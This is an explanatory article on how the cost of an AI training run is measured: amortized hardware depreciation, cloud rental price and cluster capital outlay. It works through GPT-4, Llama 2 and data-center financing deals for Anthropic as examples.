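# Amortized Hardware Cost, Cloud Rental Price and Capital Outlay as Measures of What an AI Training Run Costs

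## Why one training run has several costs

Training a large AI model means running one very long computation on thousands of specialized chips. The cost of that computation depends on how much of the chips' price it includes. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, and that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

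Both figures describe one run on one set of machines, so if OpenAI used fewer chips than Epoch AI supposes, both are too high. They differ because one counts the full price of buying the hardware and the other counts only the share of its value that the run used up. The rental price for the same machine time is a third measure, and it usually lies between the two.

### What a training run uses

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer passes text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the parameters a little, over and over. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the size of a run has a natural unit: the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one such piece of arithmetic. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

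Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, is a good example because Meta disclosed enough to calculate the size of its training run in two ways. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it in one pass over about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, running the model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Multiplying six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

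The other way starts from the machines. Accelerators are chips that do many of these operations at once; Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. One accelerator would take far too long to train a large model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster. Each server in the cluster holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and memory, and a network connects the servers fast enough for all of them to work on the same model. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, accelerators made up on average only 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy for a run. The rest of the servers made up 29 percent and the network between them 17 percent.

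A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Epoch AI's database of AI models distinguishes chip-hours from training time, so ten GPUs running for one hour count as ten chip-hours but one hour of training time. Llama 2 70B took about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or roughly 1,000 chips for 72 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of a large run waiting for memory or the network, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's methods page, gives 30 to 50 percent of peak speed as typical. At 40 percent, 1.72 million chip-hours come to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within 10 percent of the count from parameters and tokens.

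Meta could have got the same number of chip-hours by running 2,000 chips for 36 days. A cloud company would have charged about the same, and the hardware would have lost about the same total value, but Meta would have needed a cluster twice as large. Two runs that use the same amount of computation can therefore need hardware with very different purchase prices, because the cost of using hardware depends on the number of chip-hours and the cost of buying it depends on the number of chips.

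Frontier runs are much bigger than this. OpenAI likely trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, working from leaked data, estimated that the run took 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* That makes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, more than thirty times what Llama 2 70B took. These numbers are secondhand, and Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" category, in which an estimate may be off by a factor of about thirty. For GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100, running for 90 to 165 days.

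Training clusters have grown much faster than training times. Epoch AI finds that the training time of notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. So even the largest runs last months, on machines that last years.

### Hardware that outlives the run

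Companies divide their costs into capital spending, which buys things that stay useful for years, and operating expenses, which pay for things they use up as they go. Accelerators, servers and buildings are capital spending, while electricity, salaries and rent are operating expenses. If a cluster became useless on the last day of training, the cost of the run would simply be the price of the cluster plus the running costs.

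Some studies count the full purchase price of the hardware as a cost of the run. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what it would take to train a national model in Brazil or Mexico. For a 90-day run on H100s in Brazil, it adds $13.78 million for hardware and $0.10 million for electricity, for a total of $13.88 million. That total is fair for a government that owns no cluster and has to find the money to buy one. But it charges the whole cluster to its first 90 days, so any model the government trained on it afterwards would seem to cost only the electricity.

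The choice of cost measure also distorts the apparent makeup of a run's cost. Electricity is less than 1 percent of the Brazilian total, whereas Cottier and colleagues put energy at 9 percent on average, for different models on different hardware. Most of that difference comes from the amount charged for hardware. At their depreciation rate, new hardware loses about a twelfth of its value in 90 days. If the Brazilian run were charged a twelfth of its cluster's cost, electricity would rise to about 8 percent of the total.

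A builder who needs a van for a three-month job has the same difficulty. Suppose a new van costs $40,000 and would sell for $37,000 after the job, while renting one for the three months would cost $5,000. A builder who buys the van needs $40,000 up front and loses $3,000 in resale value. The cost of the van could correctly be given as $40,000, $3,000 or $5,000, depending on what the figure is for.

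Unlike vans, accelerators lose value mainly because each new generation of chips improves price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Wear matters little. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 in 2022, six times the $5,700 of its P100 in 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A buyer choosing between the two would pay no more per unit of computation for a used P100 than for an H100, however well the P100 still runs. This loss of value takes years. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and chips stay in wide use after that. GPT-4's training run lasted about three months, a small part of a chip's useful life.

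The cost also depends on ownership, because the company that trains a model may not own the machines. In 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware and trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers. Epoch AI therefore treats OpenAI's computing bill for that year as an operating expense, separate from the up-front cost of the data centers. The chips that OpenAI paid to use were capital spending for Microsoft.

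### The question each measure answers

The amortized hardware cost is the value the cluster loses during the run. Analysts normally add the cost of electricity, as Epoch AI does in its $40 million figure for GPT-4. This measure suits questions about the economics of making a model, such as whether GPT-4's revenue could cover what OpenAI and Microsoft used up in training it. A company that trains one model after another on the same cluster can add up the amortized costs without counting any chip twice.

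The cloud rental price is the number of chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud provider charges for one. It is the cost to someone who rents hardware instead of owning it, such as a university or a young company. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the hourly rate already covers electricity and networking, so neither has to be added separately. They also warn that the rental price overstates the cost for the many frontier developers who train on their own machines.

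The capital outlay is the up-front price of the cluster. It measures the barrier to entry, which is how much money a newcomer must raise and put at risk before training can begin. Cottier and colleagues recommend it over the amortized cost for this purpose. In 2023, buying the machines for a frontier training run would have taken twenty times the run's amortized cost of $40 million. Hundreds of firms could have done the run for $40 million, but only if a cloud provider had 25,000 A100s free and was willing to rent them for just three months.

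*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint public-private partnership, which would have to cover the cost of a cluster as well as a model. Its appendix lists both costs for successive generations of models, in brackets a factor of ten wide. In each generation for which it gives both, the cluster is one bracket above the training run. This gap is smaller and less precise than the one Epoch AI finds for GPT-4, but it is in the same direction.

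Public statements about training costs often leave out the measure, which makes them hard to use. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues take him to mean an amortized cost, and they may well be right, though his remark does not settle it. A billion dollars would be about twenty-five times GPT-4's amortized cost, but if he meant the price of a cluster, it would be barely more than OpenAI's partner had already spent on GPT-4's hardware.

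As Epoch AI applies them, all of these measures price only the final training run, the one large computation that produces the released model's weights. They leave out two large costs, the experiments and failed attempts before that run and the salaries of the people who designed it. Epoch AI finds that final runs took a minority of the spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The "three approaches" in the paper by Cottier and colleagues are not quite the three measures described here. The paper's third approach is the full development cost of four selected models, including staff and experiments, and the paper treats the purchase price of hardware as a separate comparison.

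Some forecasts of advanced AI depend on the choice of cost measure. Compute-anchored timeline models estimate how much computation an advanced system would take to train and when a developer could afford it. They project spending on a training run and divide it by the price of computation, in dollars per FLOP. Both figures must use the same cost measure. If the spending is the price of a whole cluster, but the price per FLOP spreads a chip's cost over years of use, the result counts all the computation the cluster will ever do as part of a run that lasts a few months. For a run like GPT-4's, the error could approach a factor of twenty, or nearly two years of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year.

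## The capital outlay for a training cluster

The capital outlay is the easiest of the three cost measures to estimate, because the length of the run and the rate at which the chips lose value make no difference to it. Cottier and colleagues start from the price of a single accelerator and scale it up to the price of a working cluster:

> Capital outlay = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23 × number of chips

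The factor of 1.64 adds the cost of the rest of the server. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs to the price of eight GPUs bought singly. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. They apply the average to chips whose servers have no known price. The factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers. In Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster, the network accounts for about 19 percent of the total price and the servers for the other 81 percent, and 1 divided by 0.81 is 1.23.

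An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that by the A100's server factor of 1.66 and the network factor of 1.23 gives about $30,600 per installed chip, twice the price of the chip alone. At that rate, the 25,000 chips that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 would cost about $770 million, close to the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues give using the earliest price they can find for each chip. By 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, an A100 cost $12,500, which would lower the cost of the cluster to about $640 million. Microsoft may have paid a different price, since buyers of that size negotiate.

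For GPU clusters, the 90 percent range runs from half to twice the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4's hardware. The GPU price is the largest source of uncertainty. The server factor is also uncertain. One published breakdown of an H100 server's costs implies about 1.4 instead of 1.64.

Uncertainty about the number of chips can matter just as much. For GPT-4.5, the formula gives a capital outlay of $2.7 billion to $6.9 billion, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at $34,000 each. Uncertainty about the chip price would widen this range.

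Across 40 estimates, the hardware for a frontier training run became 2.5 times as expensive each year, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.0. That is faster than the other trends in Cottier and colleagues' paper would suggest. The amortized cost of a run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, but runs also got longer by a factor of 1.2 a year, and a longer run uses up more of each chip's value. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 implies that cluster prices grew by a factor of only 2.0 a year. They attribute the mismatch to the different models included in each analysis. The difference matters for projections, because in three years an $800 million cluster grows to $12.5 billion at the higher rate and $6.4 billion at the lower one. For GPT-4.5, released about two years after GPT-4, the two rates imply clusters of $5 billion and $3.2 billion. Both fall inside its estimated range, so it does not settle which rate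 is right.

### Pricing Google's chips

For years Google did not sell its TPUs, so they had no purchase price to put into the formula. Cottier and colleagues estimate one by calculating a probable underestimate and a probable overestimate, then taking a value between them.

The low figure for Google's TPU v4, $2,203 per chip, is an estimate of manufacturing cost. It is based on the estimated $8,665 per GPU that Nvidia spends to make a full H100 cluster. That cost is multiplied by 0.28, because the TPU v4 has 28 percent of an H100's performance, and then by 1.48, because hardware of a given speed cost more in 2021, when the TPU v4 came out, than when the H100 did. The last step subtracts the cost of the rest of the server. The estimate does not account for Google's research and development, its smaller production volumes, or the overhead of designing the chip with Broadcom.

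The high figure is the price of a GPU with the same performance, which is $12,119 for the TPU v4. That price includes Nvidia's profit, which Google does not pay when it builds its own chips.

They then take the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is $5,176. The low and high figures each differ from it by a factor of about 2.35. An ordinary average would have been higher, at $7,161. The same method gives between $5,000 and $5,500 for each of the three earlier generations of TPU, even though the first had only 5 percent of an H100's performance.

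With the server and network factors, a TPU v4 costs Google about $10,400 installed. The 90 percent range for TPU clusters runs from a fifth of the estimate to four times it, so a cluster estimated at $500 million could have cost Google anywhere from $100 million to $2 billion.

Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, so an actual price is available. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that $35 billion buys about a million TPUs for the AI company Anthropic, or about $35,000 each. That is more than three times the estimate for the TPU v4, but the comparison is loose because the new chips are years more advanced and the price has to cover the sellers' profits. Because of those profits, an outside buyer faces a larger capital outlay than Google does for the same cluster.

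### The building and the power supply

The formula includes the network cables but leaves out the building, the cooling, the power supply and the interest on any loan that pays for the hardware.

In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled a typical data center owned by a large American cloud company, with one gigawatt of power for servers and network equipment. It assumed that all the servers were Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, which have 72 GPUs each. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, such a site needs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of AI data centers, divides the up-front sum into $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the facility, the land and utility works such as substations. Because the gigawatt excludes power for cooling and other overheads, the cost per gigawatt of the whole site's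 power is lower, typically $30 billion.

Construction therefore adds about 46 percent to the costs that Cottier and colleagues count. If the same ratio held for GPT-4, its $800 million of hardware would have needed a site costing about $370 million, for a total of nearly $1.2 billion. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from newer machines, though Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat.

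Actual projects suggest that $12 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable figure for construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data centers that developers are building for Anthropic. The developers have raised $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The debt ranges from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at one site to $13.3 billion at two others. The full cost is higher where developers also put in their own money.

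Epoch AI also finds that servers make up 60 percent of the data center's total cost of ownership, measured per year rather than up front. It converts each purchase into equal annual payments that would repay the price with interest over the asset's useful life. For an asset that lasts n years, bought at interest rate r, each dollar of the price becomes r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) dollars a year. This comes to $0.24 for servers and network, and $0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. Using the rounded figures above, servers and network cost $6.2 billion a year and the building $1.6 billion. Operating costs bring the total to $8.7 billion, close to Epoch AI's own figure of $8.5 billion.

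The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. The capital outlay is $38 billion in either case, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about how quickly chips become obsolete.

### One cluster, many runs

Charging a whole cluster to one run, as the estimate for Brazil did, overstates what that run cost. A leading chip stays at the frontier for about four years, which is enough time for fifteen runs as long as GPT-4's. Charging the cluster's full $800 million cost to each of those runs would bring the total to $12 billion.

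A training cluster also runs experiments and serves customers. Anthropic's IPO filing describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider who knew the price of every Anthropic cluster would still not know how much of that money to attribute to a particular model.

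The full price of a cluster still matters as a barrier to entry, because a developer needs control of all the chips for the whole run, even if it doesn't buy them. With 2,500 A100s instead of 25,000, GPT-4's run would have taken more than two and a half years. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year, they would have been about sixty times larger by the time it finished, and the model would not have been competitive.

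Cottier and colleagues expect that only a few large companies and government institutions will be able to afford frontier training. They think so few developers could coordinate more easily on responsible development, but they see a danger in the lack of public oversight. Costs have grown a great deal since GPT-4. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, which found that a single site could cost as much as $200 billion within a few years. Private owners hold most of the systems in the study.

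The barrier to entry also depends on who has to raise the money. If a developer can use a cluster without paying for it in advance, the price of the hardware overstates the cash the developer needs.

### Who pays for the cluster

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. It could not have bought its 2026 hardware itself because, The Decoder reports, it had no credit rating and banks would not lend it enough. Google and Broadcom did not want the chips on their own books, because Google was already spending record sums and Broadcom did not want to tie up its capital.

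In June 2026, investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys and owns the TPU racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the lease payments to pay the interest and repay the debt. The racks are collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

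The owner of the racks put in little of the money. Atlas SP Partners, a division of Apollo, formed the company that owns them, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Atlas SP's own stake is $0.8 billion, about 2 percent of the total, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale doesn't fully repay the supported lenders, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest part of the supported debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support carries 8.5 percent. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper bound on what the support is worth to investors, because the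 unsupported lenders are also last in line for repayment. On the $24 billion, the support is therefore worth at most $660 million a year.

Anthropic therefore pays a yearly bill instead of a purchase price. If the lease repays the whole debt in equal installments over five years, the payments are about $8 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's factor of $0.24 a year per dollar. Apollo (2026) says the capacity is for both training and inference (running finished models), so the payments cover more than training runs.

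The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. A capital cost estimate for a data center gives the money needed to get the site running. The owner may not have spent that much by the time it is running, as Epoch AI notes in its database documentation.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The evidence for this is good in Anthropic's case, because lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The evidence is weaker for a newcomer, because only about an eighth of the debt exposed investors directly to Anthropic, and the rest relied on a supplier that profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A company with no revenue and no such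 supplier would still face close to the full price of the cluster.

In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion more of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic through another new company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover only the gap between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. If the equipment sold for half of what Anthropic still owed, Broadcom would pay 22.5 percent of the debt and the lenders would lose the remaining 27.5 percent. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs may be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them.

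## Amortized hardware cost

The amortized hardware cost depends on the purchase price of the cluster, the age of the chips when training began, the length of the run and how quickly chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues estimate what the hardware was worth on the first day of training, then how much of that value it had lost by the last day, and finally add the cost of electricity.

### The value of the hardware at the start

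The method assumes that the price of a used chip falls as fast as the price-performance of new chips rises. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price-performance of GPUs for machine learning improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the yearly improvement is 10^0.14, or about 1.38. If a dollar buys 38 percent more computation next year, a chip bought today should then be worth 1/1.38 of its price, or 72 percent. In general:

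> Start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The purchase price includes each chip's share of the server and the network. A chip's age is counted from the date it became available, regardless of when the developer bought it. For GPUs, Cottier and colleagues set that date 90 days after the chip went on sale, to allow for shipping. For Google's TPUs, they use the announcement date.

The smooth decline is a simplification, since hardware improves in jumps with each new generation. The formula also ignores breakdowns. BLOOM, an open language model, had one or two failures a week while training on a cluster of 384 A100s. Even if two failures a week had each destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lasted 3.7 years on average. Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty, so the true loss is smaller.

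### The value lost during the run

Hardware keeps losing value at the same rate during training. For a run that lasts T years, the exact formula is:

> Amortized hardware cost = start value per chip × number of chips × (1 − 10^(−0.14 × T))

Developers often disclose neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. Analysts can more often estimate chip-hours, the product of the two, by dividing the total computation by the speed each chip achieved. Cottier and colleagues therefore replace the exact formula with one that needs only chip-hours.

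The replacement works because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The expression 10^(−0.14 × T) equals e^(−0.322 × T), where 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten. When x is small, 1 − e^(−x) is very close to x, so the share of value lost in a short run is about 0.322 × T. Multiplying T by the number of chips gives chip-years, which are chip-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year:

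> Amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

Using a chip for a year costs about 32 percent of its value at the start. The approximation is always slightly too high. For a 95-day run it gives a loss of 8.4 percent, while the exact figure is 8.0 percent. For a full-year run it gives 32 percent, while the exact figure is 28 percent, but even that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the price and the chip-hours.

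### Electricity

The running cost of the hardware has its own formula:

> Energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average draw × data center overhead × chip-hours

The rated power is the most that the chip and its share of the server should draw under load. Chips draw less than this on average during training, so Cottier and colleagues use 75 percent of it for GPUs and 43 percent for TPUs. They set the data center overhead, which covers cooling and power distribution losses, at 1.1 for the largest operators, such as Microsoft and Google, and 1.25 for everyone else. The electricity price is the average industrial price in the year the developer published the model.

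### GPT-4 worked through

Nvidia released the A100 on 14 May 2020, so with the 90-day allowance its age counts from 12 August 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days. A 95-day run that ended in mid-August would have started around 12 May 2022, when the A100 had been available for 1.75 years.

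By then, according to the formula, hardware that cost $800 million was worth 10^(−0.14 × 1.75), or 57 percent, of its price, which is $455 million. Over 95 days, or 0.26 years, it lost about 0.26 × 0.322, or 8.4 percent, of that value, which comes to $38 million. The same calculation gives $36 million for a 90-day run and $40 million for a 100-day run. The exact formula gives $37 million for 95 days.

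The electricity estimate starts with the A100's rated power of 400 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, a ratio it takes from Nvidia's H100 server, which gives 728 watts per A100. If the servers draw 75 percent of their rated power and data center overhead adds 10 percent, each chip used about 600 watts. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days is 57 million chip-hours, which used about 34 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial average in 2023, the electricity cost $2.7 million. This brings the total to $41 million, compared with the published estimate of $40 million.

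The chip-hours can also be calculated from the amount of computation. According to a July report on the brokerage platform Longport (2023), GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips ran at 32 percent of their peak speed or somewhat more. At 32 percent, the training run would take 60 million A100-hours, or 100 days on 25,000 chips. This matches the estimate of 90 to 100 days, but the match is weak evidence because the report appears to draw on the same leak. It shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other, which they would be even if the leak were wrong.

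The hardware had lost about $345 million of its value before GPT-4's training run began, and about $417 million remained when the run ended. The amortized hardware cost of GPT-4 includes neither amount.

Epoch AI's earlier method would have given a much higher cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) counted only the price of the GPUs, assumed that a developer replaces them every two years, and divided the price evenly over the hours in that period. Applied to GPT-4's whole $800 million cluster, this method charges the 95-day run 95/730 of the price, or $104 million. An even split charges as much per hour for an old chip as for a new one, even though the old chip would sell for much less. The result also depends heavily on the assumed replacement time, and using four years instead of two would halve the cost to $52 million.

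### Chips, servers, networking and energy

Most of the average shares of the amortized cost (44 percent for accelerators, 29 percent for other server parts, 17 percent for networking and 9 percent for energy) follow from the factors that Cottier and colleagues use to estimate the purchase price, so they are less of a finding than they appear to be. If energy is 9 percent of the total, hardware is 91 percent. They assume that networking is always 19 percent of hardware, which is 17 percent of the total and leaves 74 percent for the servers. Dividing that by the server factor of 1.64 gives 45 percent for the chips, which leaves 29 percent for everything else in the server.

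If a server cost only 1.4 times as much as its chips, as one breakdown of an H100 server implies, chips would account for 53 percent of the total. The energy share varies from model to model because it depends on the hardware and the number of chip-hours. For GPT-4, it is about 7 percent on the figures above.

### The growth in cost since 2016

Cottier and colleagues looked at models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they came out, and could estimate the amortized cost of 41 of them. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those costs implies that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9, doubling about every nine months. Individual models lie far from the line, and publication date explains only 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

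The first version of the paper, from June 2024, covered up to 45 models and gave the same rate as Cottier and colleagues reported in their summary, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

Excluding the models trained on TPUs leaves 22 models and raises the growth rate to a factor of about 3 a year, with an interval from 2.4 to 3.7. The line also fits better, explaining 77 percent of the variation. TPU costs are the least certain in the dataset, and they make Google's models look cheap next to models trained on GPUs. In Epoch AI's table of costs, Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4 but cost $30 million, three-quarters as much. A trend line through both kinds of model mixes Google's cost of building chips with the prices its competitors pay Nvidia. The factor of 3 is probably the better guide to how fast costs grow for a developer without its own chips.

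The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 gives a similar rate, but choosing models by their distance above the general trend in computation gives slower growth, because it leaves out many early models. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that cost grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year for 25 large-scale systems and about 3.1 for all 124 systems in its dataset. The large-scale group included DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were unusually expensive for 2017 and so made later systems look less exceptional.

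The paper's best-known projection extends the trend from GPT-4 and concludes that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, and growth of 2.4 times per year over the following 3.8 years multiplies that by about 28, to $1.1 billion. The low end of the interval gives about $560 million and the high end $2.3 billion. The first billion-dollar run would come in November 2027 at the low end and in March 2026 at the high end.

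Later estimates fall somewhat short of the central projection. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million, above the trend at the time. But according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, which tracks the highest of Epoch AI's estimates, the record in July 2026 was still only about ten times GPT-4's cost, while the trend implies eighteen times. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing.

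Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 lists training costs as rising 3.5-fold a year, although its page on cost trends still gives 2.4. The higher figure is close to the fivefold yearly growth in computation for frontier language models divided by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip price-performance since 2023. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4 onward, the largest run would cost $4.7 billion by the start of 2027, roughly nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year has fit the published cost estimates better.

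### Sensitivity to the depreciation rate

The rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year has a 90 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.18. When Cottier and colleagues used 0.10, their cost estimates fell by 15 percent on average, and with 0.18 they rose by 10 percent. They also tried 0.30, which corresponds to Nvidia's claim that a single GPU's performance in running AI models had improved a thousandfold in ten years, and their estimates rose by 30 percent on average. None of the three rates significantly changed the estimated growth rate of costs.

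Doubling the rate at which hardware loses value might be expected to double the cost of using it. It does not, because the rate enters the calculation twice. Faster depreciation means that training uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but it also means that the hardware was worth less when training began. For a 95-day run on GPT-4's cluster, the formula gives:

| Depreciation rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Value at start of run | Share lost in 95 days | Hardware cost of the run |
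|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $535 million | 6.0% | $32 million |
| 0.14 | $455 million | 8.4% | $38 million |
| 0.18 | $387 million | 10.8% | $42 million |
| 0.30 | $239 million | 18.0% | $43 million |

The two effects balance at a constant depreciation rate of about 0.25, where GPT-4's hardware cost reaches its maximum of $44 million. Any higher rate lowers the cost. This maximum holds as long as the cluster's price when new and the dates are right.

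This protection depends on the age of the chips. The A100 had been available for 1.75 years when GPT-4's training began, so depreciation had plenty of time to lower the start value. If a run begins as soon as a chip becomes available, the start value is the full purchase price whatever the rate, and the amortized cost rises almost in proportion to the rate. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.30 would then roughly double the cost. The choice of rate therefore matters most for developers who train on the newest chips. The evidence on the right rate is mixed, since an A100 cost only a sixth less in 2022 than in 2020.

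The assumed dates matter less. Cottier and colleagues varied the gaps between a chip's release, the start of training and the model's publication. Estimated costs fell by 4 percent on average when they assumed older hardware at the start of training, and rose by 10 percent when they assumed newer hardware.

### How large the error could be

To estimate the overall error, Cottier and colleagues gave each input a range of plausible values and ran a simulation that drew from all the ranges at once. For models trained on GPUs, 90 percent of the results fell between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate, and for models trained on TPUs the range was 0.2 to 5 times. GPT-4's run could therefore have cost between $12 million and $160 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from the chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of three, and the price of the chips, which could be off by a factor of two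 for GPUs.

Developers have rarely published both the cost of a run and the hardware it used, so the amortized estimate can be checked against only two runs, and it was too low for both. BLOOM's final run used 1.16 million A100-hours. The whole project cost about €3 million, and the final run took 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million. Meta trained the language model OPT-175B in 793.5 hours. In its training logbook, Meta put the cost at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total, while the amortized estimate was $0.7 million, about 65 percent lower.

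Cottier and colleagues suggest that OPT's cluster cost more per hour than the number of GPUs implies, or that the logbook's hourly figure was approximate. If the $2,500 was a rental rate, it also included the owner's profit, so the amortized estimate should be lower. Two small models are weak evidence about the frontier, but both estimates were too low, as they would be if some costs were missing.

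### Costs the measure leaves out

The formulas do not include interest. An owner who borrowed to buy GPT-4's cluster would have had $455 million tied up in it when the run began. Three months of interest on that sum would be $7 million to $10 million at 5.75 to 8.5 percent, the rates on most of the debt for Anthropic's chips.

The formulas also leave out the building and power supply, which cost roughly $370 million for GPT-4's share of a data center. If the annual cost, including interest, is 13% of that amount, the 95-day run's share is about $12 million. By this rough estimate, adding the building, the power supply and interest on the hardware raises GPT-4's cost from $41 million to a little over $60 million, an increase of about half.

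Idle time is harder to price. The formula counts only the hours when the chips are training the model, but chips also lose value between jobs. If a cluster works 80 percent of the time and the owner wants its jobs to cover the idle time, each job has to carry a quarter more hardware cost. For GPT-4, the most that idle time could add is the $345 million in value that its hardware lost before training. Some of that loss belongs to other models if the cluster trained or ran them. If Microsoft had bought all the chips in 2020 and left them unused until 2022, it would have lost the same $345 million, and GPT-4's amortized cost would still be $40 million.

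The measure also excludes the cost of the people who built the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including their equity. They assumed that the typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model and that a full-time employee cost about $330,000 a year. The number of contributors listed rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development was an estimated $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. All of these figures exclude data acquisition, maintenance and data center employees.

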